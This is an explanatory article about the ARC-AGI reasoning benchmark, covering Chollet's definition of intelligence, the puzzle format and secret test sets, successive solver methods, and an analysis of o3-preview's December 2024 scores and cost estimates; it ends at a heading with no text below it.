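# ARC-AGI: a benchmark designed by a skeptic, and the dispute over what its defeat shows

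## What is ARC-AGI, and how was it meant to resist memorization?

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for measuring how well an AI system solves problems it has not seen before. François Chollet published the first version in November 2019 with a long theoretical paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He was then a researcher at Google, best known for creating Keras, a software library for building neural networks. Each puzzle shows a few small colored grids before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

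Most people can do this without practice, but for about five years AI systems mostly could not. In December 2024, an unreleased preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on a hidden set of the puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computation. Observers have disagreed ever since about whether that was general reasoning, computation-heavy search or training for the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), reports that by early 2026 the best models exceeded 96% on this first version. Two harder versions followed. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) also uses grid puzzles, and the best model in the survey scored 84.6% on it. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) uses small games without instructions.

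Chollet is a skeptic of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of it. In an August 2024 keynote, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued that such models could not become artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is as broadly capable as a person. Earlier that year, he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, set up ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs the test and pays prizes for open-source solutions. The test, which Chollet had called ARC, for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, then became ARC-AGI. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote that the longer name makes it sound as if solving the puzzles amounts to AGI. Chollet has denied that it does, and describes the test as a research tool.

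### Skill and intelligence

Chollet objected that AI researchers kept measuring progress by building systems that beat people at one particular task, first chess, then Go, then video games. Chess skill is good evidence of broader ability in a person, because people have to learn the game, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn a good deal else. A machine can reach the same level using methods that don't carry over to other tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but building it taught researchers little about human thought.

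Chollet argued that a system can gain skill without intelligence in two ways. Developers can build in their own knowledge of the task (he calls built-in knowledge "priors"), or they can give the system more training data. To show how far data alone can go, he described a lookup table that stores past situations with the right move for each, and answers a new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. Given unlimited examples, such a table could master any video game, but almost nothing in it would carry over to a different game. He thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually close to that table. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

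If this is right, skill at a single task cannot demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn many new tasks. Chollet used this point to answer AI researchers' old complaint that critics change the standard for intelligence every time a machine succeeds at something. He thought the critics had been right about chess, because the program's play showed the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

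### The definition

Chollet defined the intelligence of a system as the efficiency with which it acquires skill over some range of tasks, relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Schematically, each task in the range contributes

**skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)**

and the system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. Skill is the level the system ends up reaching on the task. Priors are the useful information about the task that the system contained at the start, and experience is the useful new information it receives in training. Generalization difficulty is how far the right behavior at test time departs from the simplest behavior that would have been perfect in training. (The full formula also weights each task by how much the evaluator values it, and averages over the different courses of training a system might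 go through.)

The simplest rule that fits the training data can fail on new data. Chollet gives an example with three points on a line. A learner sees two of them, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". About the shortest rule that fits both is "true if the number is above zero", but it gets the third point wrong, because −0.1 is labeled "true". A longer program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Generalization difficulty measures how much a program needs, beyond the shortest rule that fits the training data, to handle new cases.

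He quantified these ideas using the lengths of computer programs. Suppose someone already has the shortest program that fits a task's training examples, plus the learning system as it stood at the start. The task's generalization difficulty is the fraction of the shortest full solution that they would still have to write, in this example 0.5. Now suppose two learners both reach a skill of 1 on this task, starting from priors of 0.1, but the quick one needs 0.3 units of experience and the slow one 0.9. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the quick learner 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 and the slow one 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5. A system that contained the complete solution from the beginning gets zero for the task, however well it performs, because it had nothing to generalize.

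Nobody can compute this for a real system, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. The puzzles are a practical substitute. An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, and the test is meant to keep priors and experience small and roughly equal for everyone, which is much weaker than measuring efficiency. The formula also has no term for computation, so the 2019 definition doesn't penalize a system for using enormous amounts of it on every puzzle. Chollet listed computing time and energy as possible additions, but left them out because he thought it was more useful at the time to focus on how efficiently a system uses information.

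*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer commentary, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet would hardly object, since he wrote that he was offering a definition researchers could act on rather than the one true definition.

### What a puzzle looks like

A task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few example pairs, 3.3 on average, and usually one test grid. Each pair has an input grid and an output grid. A grid can have any height and width from 1 to 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colors. The solver sees the example pairs and the test input, and has to produce the whole test output, including its height and width.

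ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a toy task with three example pairs. The first input is a square of four cells, three black and the top left one blue, and the output is all blue. The second input has a yellow cell at the bottom left, and the output is all yellow. The third has a pink cell, also at the bottom left, and the output is all pink. The test input has a light blue cell at the bottom right. The rule is that the one colored cell fills the square, and most people will have the answer before they have put that rule into words.

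A language model normally gets the same task as text, in rows of integers, with one integer for each color (0 for black, 1 for blue and so on; the choice is arbitrary):

```
example 1    [[1, 0], [0, 0]]   becomes   [[1, 1], [1, 1]]
example 2    [[0, 0], [4, 0]]   becomes   [[4, 4], [4, 4]]
example 3    [[0, 0], [6, 0]]   becomes   [[6, 6], [6, 6]]
test         [[0, 0], [0, 8]]   becomes   ?
```

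The correct answer is `[[8, 8], [8, 8]]`. In all three examples the colored cell is in the left column, so the rule "fill the square with the color in the left column" fits them all, but it fails on the test grid, whose left column is black. The color 8 never appears in the examples either, so a memorized table of which color leads to which output would not help. By Chollet's measure the task is still trivial, because about the simplest rule that fits the examples (find the color, fill the square) also solves the test.

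Real puzzles are bigger and their rules are less obvious. One requires the solver to clean random specks off a picture, another to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off a red obstacle, and another to find which shape occurs most often. The text format also obscures which cells touch vertically, because it places them a whole row apart. In the largest grids, that means thirty numbers apart in a string of 900. Mitchell notes that people naturally use their eyes on these grids, while Chollet thought of them as a setting for abstract pattern recognition in two dimensions, not as a test of vision.

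An answer must match the correct grid in shape, color and position, so a grid with 899 of 900 cells right earns no credit. Chollet originally allowed three tries per test grid, to allow for ambiguous puzzles and accidental errors. The limit is now two. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, which uses the same format, a solver submits two outputs for each test grid and gets the point if either is exactly right. A few tasks have more than one test grid, so a set of 100 tasks can produce a score like 75.7%.

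### The defenses against memorization

Every task has its own rule, and Chollet wrote most of the tasks by hand. If a program had generated them, a developer could have reverse-engineered the program or used it to produce unlimited practice material. With handmade tasks, a solver that has stored the answers to the first four hundred should get little help with the next one.

He also tried to make outside knowledge useless. The puzzles assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions that people seem to be born with or acquire very early. Chollet took the list from work by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others. It covers objects (they hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact), agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and elementary geometry such as symmetry and the difference between inside and outside. The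 puzzles contain no words, no pictures of real things such as animals, and no arrows, since people have to learn what an arrow means. Quantities stay below about ten. A system trained on the whole internet should therefore have no great advantage over one that was not, and comparing a machine with a person is fairer than it would be on a history exam.

The small number of examples limits the solver's experience. *PotARCin* (2026) explains that, in the terms of the definition, the example pairs are the experience and the rule the solver infers from them is the new skill. The lookup table from Chollet's argument needs a dense supply of examples, and three pairs are far too few. Guessing won't work either, because a 10 by 10 output grid in ten colors can take 10<sup>100</sup> forms and there are no multiple-choice options to eliminate.

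ARC's other defenses against memorization would fail if developers could see the test beforehand. Chollet had in mind the example of ANALOGY, a program that the researcher Thomas Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Evans knew what the puzzles looked like and had worked out how to solve them himself, so the program's success was really his. Chollet therefore wanted what he called developer-aware generalization, meaning success on problems that are new to both the system and the people who built it, which requires secret test tasks.

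Each puzzle gives only about three examples, but developers can still train a system on many other puzzles in the same style. Chollet expected ARC tasks to be hard to mass-produce, but by 2024 contestants were training language models on large numbers of artificial ARC-like puzzles and on altered copies of the public ones. This disappointed Mitchell, who had liked the test because a solver was not supposed to need much training for it.

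### Who sees which tasks

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks. The 2019 paper divided them into 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that stayed secret. Since mid-2024 there have been two secret sets of 100, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400, mostly easy | Anyone | Learning the format and the core knowledge |
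| Public evaluation | 400, harder | Anyone | Developers' own checks |
| Semi-private | 100 | ARC Prize, and companies whose models receive the tasks over the internet | Testing commercial models |
| Private | 100 | A very small number of trusted people | Scoring the prize competition on offline machines |

ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial language models. A model such as GPT-4o runs on its owner's computers, so testing it requires sending the puzzles there, and ARC Prize did not want to send its most closely guarded ones. Its current policy requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but it acknowledges that some may still leak over time. Competition entries run on machines without internet access, which excludes these models.

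Scores on the public sets are less trustworthy. The tasks and many worked solutions are on GitHub, a code-sharing site whose contents are used to train language models. The presence of test material in a model's training data is called contamination. But contamination cannot fully explain the inflated public scores. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won the 2020 competition solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones, and that program was not a language model and had not been trained on any text. ARC Prize thinks its author may have fitted it too closely to the public tasks, or those tasks may be easier.

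Even the private set leaked a little information through its scores. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and estimate that the organizers gave out about 10,000 scores. When a contestant changes a program and the score rises, the contestant learns a little about the hidden tasks, and this information adds up over thousands of submissions.

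### How a machine can attempt a puzzle

In 2019 Chollet suggested program search, in which a computer looks through many candidate procedures for one that reproduces the puzzle's examples, then runs that procedure on the test grid. A developer first writes a small language of basic operations, such as "rotate", "find the largest object" or "fill with this color", and the computer tries combinations of them. On the toy task it would soon find "find the colored cell, fill the square". But the number of combinations grows quickly, and a hundred basic operations already allow a hundred million four-step programs. ARC Prize has acknowledged that someone with unlimited computing power could solve the puzzles by trying every combination, and it caps computation in its competition for that reason.

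A language model can also write an answer directly, one piece of text after another. Newer models first produce a chain of thought, which is intermediate text written while working towards an answer, such as a guess at the rule followed by a check against each example. One complete, independent attempt at a task is called a sample. Because a model's output varies between attempts, a tester can draw many samples and submit the most common answer.

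Long chains of thought and large numbers of samples both add to inference compute, the computation a system uses while answering rather than during training. Mitchell illustrates the difference with older systems. A neural network that reads handwriting takes a lot of computation to train but then classifies each new letter almost instantly. Deep Blue had no training but did an immense amount of searching during the game. Models such as o3 use a lot of computation both in training and in answering.

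### What Chollet expected a solution to mean

Chollet thought that if a machine could solve ARC at a human level, people could program it by showing it a few demonstrations. This would work for a wide range of tasks that otherwise require human fluid intelligence, the psychologists' term for the ability to solve unfamiliar problems rather than apply learned skills. He called this highly speculative and compared it with the hopes that the AI pioneer Allen Newell had placed in chess in 1973, which had not been fulfilled.

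Chollet acknowledged several weaknesses in ARC. He had no measure of how much generalization each puzzle required, and nobody had checked whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related objection that a definition tied so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. Chollet also worried that the 1,000 tasks might share enough concepts for some unintelligent shortcut to work. He planned public competitions on the secret tasks because he expected contestants to find any such shortcut quickly.

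## How did AI systems do on it before o3?

For about three years after ARC-AGI-1 appeared, the leading solvers contained no machine learning. Language models scored close to zero. In 2024 several people found ways to make language models perform much better on the benchmark, and the best scores rose from about a third of the hidden tasks to just over half.

### The 2020 contest

Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, ran the first contest in the spring of 2020. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test, reports that 913 teams competed for a prize pool of $20,000. Johan Sokrates Wind, who used the name Icecuber, won by solving about 21% of the 100 private tasks, with three guesses for each test grid.

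His program was a simple example of program search. Wind wrote 42 functions that each turn one grid into another, for example by cropping it, filling in the inside of a shape or erasing a color. Some have several variants (erasing has one for each of the ten colors), which makes 142 in all. As Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) explain in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, the program applies every function to the puzzle's input grids, then every function to each of the results, and so on, up to chains of four. There are about 400 million such chains, but many produce the same grids. For example, rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, so the program drops that branch. This leaves up to ten million candidates for a puzzle.

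The program also runs each chain on the test grid, so when a chain reproduces the examples, its answer is ready. If no chain fits exactly, the program overlays partial results to match the example outputs as closely as it can. It then ranks what it has found by complexity and submits three answers.

The runner-up scored 19% using 50 functions and an evolutionary method for choosing which chains to try. The two programs together could solve about 31%.

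The people who built these systems did much of the thinking themselves. *Formal Fields* (2020), written by another contestant, reports that Wind spent time guessing which ideas the hidden puzzles might use so that he could add them to his functions. Evans had done something similar with ANALOGY, but without having to guess. In Chollet's terms, the 142 functions are priors, and a high score that depends on them partly measures how well Wind guessed. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) quotes Wind as writing, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI".

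Melanie Mitchell and her collaborators wrote that paper, and they also ran Wind's program on 160 new puzzles that they had made easier than the originals, ten for each of 16 simple concepts. Averaged over the concepts, people got 91% of the test grids right and the program got 51%. The program scored 77% on puzzles about extending something to a boundary but only 23% on puzzles about copying, while people scored above 90% on both. One would expect this unevenness from a fixed list of functions that suits some concepts better than others.

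### What enumeration says about the test

Chollet has written that basic enumeration of programs could reach "up to 50%" on ARC-AGI-1 years before language models made any progress on it, but no single program scored that high. The figure seems to come from ARC Prize (2024), which reported that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team in the 2020 contest. All of the teams used some variant of brute-force program search. Scoring 49% would have required knowing which team's program to trust on each task.

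The count still shows a weakness in the test. ARC Prize concluded that a large fraction of the tasks carried little information about general intelligence, which seems right. If short chains of ready-made operations can solve nearly half the private set, a score below about 50% is weak evidence of anything beyond search, at least until someone checks which puzzles were solved. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that ARC Prize removed or redesigned such tasks when it made ARC-AGI-2.

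Enumeration also runs out quickly. A fifth step would have taken Wind from 400 million chains to nearly 60 billion. *MADIL* (2025), which describes a solver that looks for the shortest description of a puzzle's grids, puts the practical limit of brute-force search at three or four steps. In that solver's own language, only four of the public evaluation tasks had a correct solution that short. (Wind's program nevertheless solved about twice as many of them as MADIL did, so his functions were well chosen.)

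Lab42, a nonprofit AI lab in Davos, ran two more contests, in 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. By the time ARC Prize launched a competition in June 2024, the record on the private set was only 33%.

### Chollet's case against language models

GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 scored close to zero, and in 2024 GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set when it answered each puzzle directly. Chollet explained these results on the day of the launch in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a language model as a very large memory that stores many small problem-solving procedures during training, then fetches and applies the one that fits a new problem. Six months later, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he shortened this to "memorize, fetch, apply".

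Patel objected that the models were already getting 95% on a set of school math problems, which surely required reasoning. One problem gives the fractions of a class of 30 who are 11, 12 and 13 years old and asks how many students are some other age. Chollet answered that people use "reasoning" for two different abilities. The first is putting new numbers into a known template for a type of problem and working out the answer, which he was happy to call reasoning if others wanted to. The second is building a new procedure from pieces of old ones when there is no template. This is much harder, and each ARC puzzle requires it. He thought memory still helped here, since it supplies the pieces.

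Patel asked why it should matter if a model has seen practically everything in training. Chollet replied that nobody can train a model on everything it will meet, because the world keeps changing. Patel also offered an apparent counterexample. Google had given Gemini 1.5 a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate it. If that is right, the model learned something new from its prompt, with no change to its weights.

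Chollet rejected a more mundane explanation for the low scores, that the models couldn't read the grids. He said that a language model fine-tuned (trained a little further) on some ARC tasks does well on small variations of them, so it must be able to read the grids and carry out the rules. It fails when the task is unfamiliar. This is good evidence that models could read grids given as text, but they had serious trouble reading grids given as pictures, as Ryan Greenblatt was finding out at about the same time.

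### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, spent about six days that June trying to show that language models could do better. His system, which he described in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), works like this:

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and in several text formats, which list, for example, the cells that make up each shape and the cells that change between input and output. The prompt also includes worked examples that Greenblatt wrote by hand.
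2. The model reasons about the rule and writes a Python program to carry it out. It does this about 5,000 times for each puzzle.
3. Ordinary software runs all the programs on the puzzle's example pairs.
4. The system picks the 12 most promising failures, shows GPT-4o what each one actually produced, and collects about 3,000 attempts to fix them.
5. The programs that get every example right vote on the test grid, and the system submits the most popular answers.

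Greenblatt's method solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen public evaluation tasks with three guesses each, or 48% with two. Without the revision step, the score was 37%, and Greenblatt estimated that he would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to make up the difference. Each doubling of the number of programs added only about three percentage points. He also found that GPT-4o could not reliably read the colors in images of grids larger than 12 by 12, so some of its failures came from poor vision rather than poor reasoning.

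Greenblatt at first called his result a record. Readers pointed out that earlier systems had also passed 50% on the public tasks and then done far worse on the private ones, and that GPT-4o had probably seen the public tasks in training. He agreed that he should not have claimed a record. ARC Prize then ran a version of his system with 2,048 programs per puzzle on the new semi-private set, where it scored 43%, compared with 42% on the public tasks. If GPT-4o had been remembering answers, the score should have dropped on tasks it had never seen.

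In response to Chollet's argument, Greenblatt pointed out that nobody would solve these puzzles by testing 6,000 random Python programs. For one program in several thousand to be right, the model must already have got quite close to the rule from the examples. He thought this had to count as learning something, even if a person learns much more from the same three pairs. GPT-4o needed about 8,000 candidates in Python, a general-purpose language, whereas Wind had needed up to ten million in a small language he designed for these puzzles.

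Chollet replied that generating programs and checking them is program search, and that the best way to keep the search manageable is to let a neural network suggest where to look. In the Patel interview he had described program search and language models as opposite ends of one scale. Program search combines a few simple operations in long chains, while a language model has an enormous store of procedures but combines them only shallowly. On this view, Greenblatt had built the hybrid that Chollet was recommending, and the model on its own still scored 5%. In effect, they agreed about how the system worked but disagreed about how much credit GPT-4o deserved. Some readers gave most of the credit to Greenblatt, who had studied the puzzles and designed the procedure around them. He accepted part of it, and said that a large share of his time had gone into writing prompts and making the grids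 easier for the model to read.

It was an expensive week. Greenblatt spent around $40,000, and his system used over 1,000 times as much computation per puzzle as earlier entries.

Jeremy Berman, a startup founder, improved on the design later in 2024 using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As Berman explains in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, his system evolves a population of Python programs. Sonnet writes up to 250 programs, and the system ranks them by how many examples they solve completely, then by how many cells they get right. It asks Sonnet for ten revised versions of each of the ten best, then runs two smaller rounds. If thirty programs solve the first two examples and only one other solves the third, this ranking may never select that program, even though it has the idea the others lack. A parallel track therefore puts several programs into one prompt, including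 at least one that handles each example well.

Berman's system writes at most about 500 programs per puzzle. He had to stay within 12 hours and $10,000 for 500 tasks, or $20 a puzzle. The system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, while Sonnet alone got 14%. It is hard to tell how much the evolution contributed, because Berman also used a different model from Greenblatt's. When he compared methods on 60 training tasks, with 200 programs per task, four rounds of 50 solved 45 tasks and a single round of 200 solved 42, a difference small enough to be luck.

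Berman doubted that the approach would work for everything else. An ARC solver can test any guess by running it on the examples, but a system judging whether an argument is sound has no such check.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Neither system could enter the main, offline competition, which gave each entry one graphics processor and 12 hours for 100 tasks, or about seven minutes per task. The best entries used smaller language models and trained them in two stages.

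The first stage takes place before the contest and uses large numbers of artificial puzzles in the ARC style. The second, test-time training, takes place during the contest. For each new puzzle, the system makes altered copies of the examples by flipping them or swapping colors, then adjusts the model's weights on these copies before asking for an answer. The toy puzzle from the previous section shows why this can help so much. Its second example turns `[[0, 0], [4, 0]]` into a grid of 4s. Mirroring that example from left to right and replacing 4 with 8 gives `[[0, 0], [0, 8]]`, which turns into a grid of 8s. This is the test grid and its answer. Altered copies of real puzzles reveal much less, but the model can still learn from them which differences to ignore. The developer decided that direction and color were among those differences.

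Jack Cole, an early user of test-time training, had reached about 35% with a model of only 240 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network; large models have many billions). Chollet told Patel that such a system gets 1% or 2% without test-time training. A team at MIT measured a sixfold improvement over the same kind of model without the method, and scored 53% on the public evaluation tasks. The MIT researchers then joined a group from Cornell that had generated 400,000 artificial puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The Cornell group had found that a model trained to write programs and a model trained to output the answer grid directly solve different puzzles, even with the same design and training data, so using both solves more of them.

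Cole's team, MindsAI, had the top score in the 2024 competition, 55.5%, but could not win a prize because it did not publish its code. First place went to a team called the ARChitects.

| System | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's program search (2020) | 39% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-4o, one answer | 9% | 5% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one answer | 21% | 14% | – |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, one answer | 21% | 18% | – |
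| Greenblatt, with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% | – |
| MIT and Cornell | 62.8% | 47.5% | – |
| Berman, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5% | 53.6% | – |
| The ARChitects | – | – | 53.5% |
| MindsAI | – | – | 55.5% |

ARC Prize was surprised that the two leaderboards stayed so close, since entrants on the public one had about 1,000 times the computing budget and could use the best commercial models. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards' puzzle sets may differ in difficulty. The competition entries differed in which puzzles they solved, and a large group of them combined could solve 81% of the private set.

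### Were the new methods fair?

Mitchell was surprised that these methods did so well, but also disappointed, and not only by the practice puzzles. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, she wrote that she had also liked the test because solvers were supposed to work from a few examples per task and use little computation. The new systems made extra examples for themselves and generated thousands of candidate answers. She suggested calling this "the bitter lesson of ARC", after an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that large amounts of data and computation beat built-in knowledge.

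The rules allowed all of this. ARC Prize supplied 400 training tasks for practice and gave its top two paper awards to the Cornell and MIT work. The complaint about computation applies much more to Greenblatt and Berman than to the ARChitects, who had one processor for half a day. Chollet's 2019 definition also left computation out.

Chollet agreed with only part of the objection. He told Patel that test-time training was what language models had been missing, because an ordinary model is frozen when it answers and this one adapts to the task. But he was as strict as Mitchell about practice puzzles. He said that a system that trains on millions of them is relying on overlap with the test, and that a five-year-old who has never seen one would do much better.

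The organizers allowed systems to practice on similar puzzles, so those that did could fairly win the prize money, but the practice affects what a score of 55% means. The leaderboards reported only the score. Chollet's formula also divides by experience, so a system that has practiced on 400,000 of these puzzles earns far less credit for that score than a person who has practiced on none.

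## What did o3 score in December 2024, and what did it cost?

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI previewed o3 in a broadcast. ARC Prize joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its senior vice president of research, Mark Chen, to present the model's scores on ARC-AGI-1. o3 solved 75.7% of the semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 170 times the compute. Two days earlier, the record on that set had been Berman's 53.6%. OpenAI's models had been improving quickly. A list by Knoop in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) gives 32% for o1 on its high setting and about 50% for o1 pro.

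ARC Prize had not expected the benchmark to be beaten so soon. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which describes the situation as of December 5, cites the unclaimed grand prize as "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". It also estimates that a method like Greenblatt's could reach 85%, but only with about 100 million programs per puzzle and a budget of several million dollars for 100 puzzles.

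OpenAI never released the model that took the test. The company confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, so ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) calls the December model o3-preview.

### The four results

ARC Prize tested o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks, and OpenAI chose how much compute to use. On each set, o3 made 6 attempts, or samples, per task in one run and 1,024 in the other. ARC Prize labels the 6-sample runs "high efficiency" and the 1,024-sample runs "low efficiency". These labels are easy to misread, so this table uses the number of samples. The costs are the ones ARC Prize currently publishes.

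| Set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Total cost | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 | $26 | 1.3 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 | $4,560 | 13.8 |
| Public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $66,772 | $167 | – |
| Public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $760,000 | $1,900 | – |

Tokens are the pieces of text, mostly words and parts of words, that a model reads and writes. AI companies charge by the token.

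The public scores are higher by 7 points in the smaller runs and 4 in the larger ones. Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than 10 points as a sign that a system fits the public tasks too closely, so o3-preview passed that check. The check can detect whether a model has memorized the public evaluation tasks, but it is less useful for measuring the effect of practice on other ARC puzzles. o3-preview had such practice, because OpenAI trained it on 75% of the public training set.

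### More attempts of the same length

Dividing the tokens by the number of attempts gives the length of an average attempt on the semi-private set:

- 33.5 million ÷ (100 tasks × 6 samples) ≈ 55,800 tokens
- 5.7 billion ÷ (100 tasks × 1,024 samples) ≈ 55,700 tokens

In the expensive run, o3 attempted each puzzle from scratch 1,024 times, and each attempt produced almost exactly as much text as in the cheaper run. Some procedure then reduced these attempts to the two answers that the rules allow. ARC Prize did not say what the procedure was, though Interconnects said it was probably a vote. Each task took about 11 times as long as in the cheaper run but produced 170 times as much text, so OpenAI must have run many of the attempts at once.

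The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) estimated that o3 produced about 137 pages of text per attempt, and about 43 million words across all 1,024 attempts at one puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The extra samples raised the score by 11.8 points. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added 1.6 points on average. Greenblatt had gained about three points per doubling, but his score was around 50%, where there were more solvable puzzles left. At the prices in the table, the larger run cost about $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved about 12 more puzzles, which is around $38,000 for each additional puzzle.

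On the public set, the same division gives about 46,000 tokens per attempt in the 6-sample run but only 23,000 in the 1,024-sample run. The model may have made only about half the stated number of attempts, or the token count may be wrong. Chollet's report on the test does not explain the difference. Only the semi-private runs therefore support the finding that the attempts stayed the same length.

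### Three prices for the same tokens

Since OpenAI never sold o3-preview, the model never had a price. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model, and it has changed its choice of model twice. The token counts have stayed the same throughout. Here is what they come to at each price:

| Price used | Per million tokens | Semi-private, 6 samples | Semi-private, 1,024 samples | Public, 6 samples |
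|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $2,010 | $342,000 | $6,660 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $20,100 | $3,420,000 | $66,600 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $2,680 | $456,000 | $8,880 |

On the day of the announcement, ARC Prize put the cost of the 6-sample public run at $6,677, which matches o1's price. It gave no dollar figure for the 1,024-sample runs because OpenAI had not settled the pricing, but said they used roughly 172 times as much compute. At $20 a task for the smaller run, that would imply about $3,400 a task for the larger one.

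In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to using o1-pro's price, $600 per million output tokens (OpenAI, *o1-pro*), to estimate o3's cost, which made every estimate ten times higher. Articles such as Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* followed. Knoop explained that o1-pro was closer to o3 in how much compute it used to answer, though it was still only a proxy (quoted in BusinessGhana, *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*).

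The March figure may well have been too high. Interconnects cites a report that o1-pro generates several answers in parallel and chooses the most common. If o1-pro's high price covers those hidden extra answers, then applying that price to every token of all 1,024 samples counts the repetition twice. The same doubt applies to o3-pro, which costs ten times as much per token as the released o3 in Microsoft's price list (2025).

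In December 2025, ARC Prize adopted the o3-pro price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the $26 and $4,560 per task. (The exact figure for the smaller run is $26.80, which Chollet's text rounds to $27.) But one row of the published table seems not to have been updated. The $66,772 for the 6-sample public run still fits the o1-pro price. At the o3-pro price it should be about $8,900, or $22 a task instead of $167. The error makes six attempts at a public puzzle look six times as expensive as six attempts at a hidden one, although they used fewer tokens.

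These figures are retail prices, not what OpenAI spent, and retail prices can change suddenly. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of the released o3 from $40 to $8 per million output tokens for the same model. At $8, the 1,024-sample run on the semi-private set would cost $456 a task, still far more than the roughly $5 a task that ARC Prize had paid people.

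The cost of a score like this then fell much faster than Ord had predicted. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he estimated that the computing cost of a given result was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, the larger run would take about five years to become a thousand times cheaper and so compete with people on price. Less than a year after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a task. Willison's *GPT-5.2* (2025) quotes ARC Prize's calculation that this was about 390 times more efficient than o3-preview. The multiple would be about 290 if o3-preview were priced at the original o1 rate and about 2,900 at the o1-pro rate, but all three are far above fourfold.

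### How precise is a score on 100 tasks?

Suppose the semi-private tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar puzzles, and the model can solve a fraction *p* of the pool. On a draw of *n* tasks, its score will typically miss *p* by about

**√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)**

which is called the standard error. For the smaller run this is √(0.757 × 0.243 ÷ 100), or about 4 percentage points. For the larger run it is about 3. Doubling these gives the usual 95% range, so the scores are compatible with true rates of about 67% to 84% and 81% to 94%.

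The 87.5% was therefore less than one standard error above ARC Prize's 85% target. On another 100 tasks of the same difficulty, the model could easily have scored just below the target. But even the smaller run scored too far above both GPT-4o's 5% from earlier that year and Berman's 53.6% for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

The gain from the extra compute is also probably real. Both runs used the same 100 tasks, so an easy draw of tasks would have raised both scores. This makes the difference between the scores more reliable than their separate standard errors suggest. On the public set, which is four times as large and has standard errors below 2 points, the score rose by 8.7 points.

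### Why OpenAI did not win the prize

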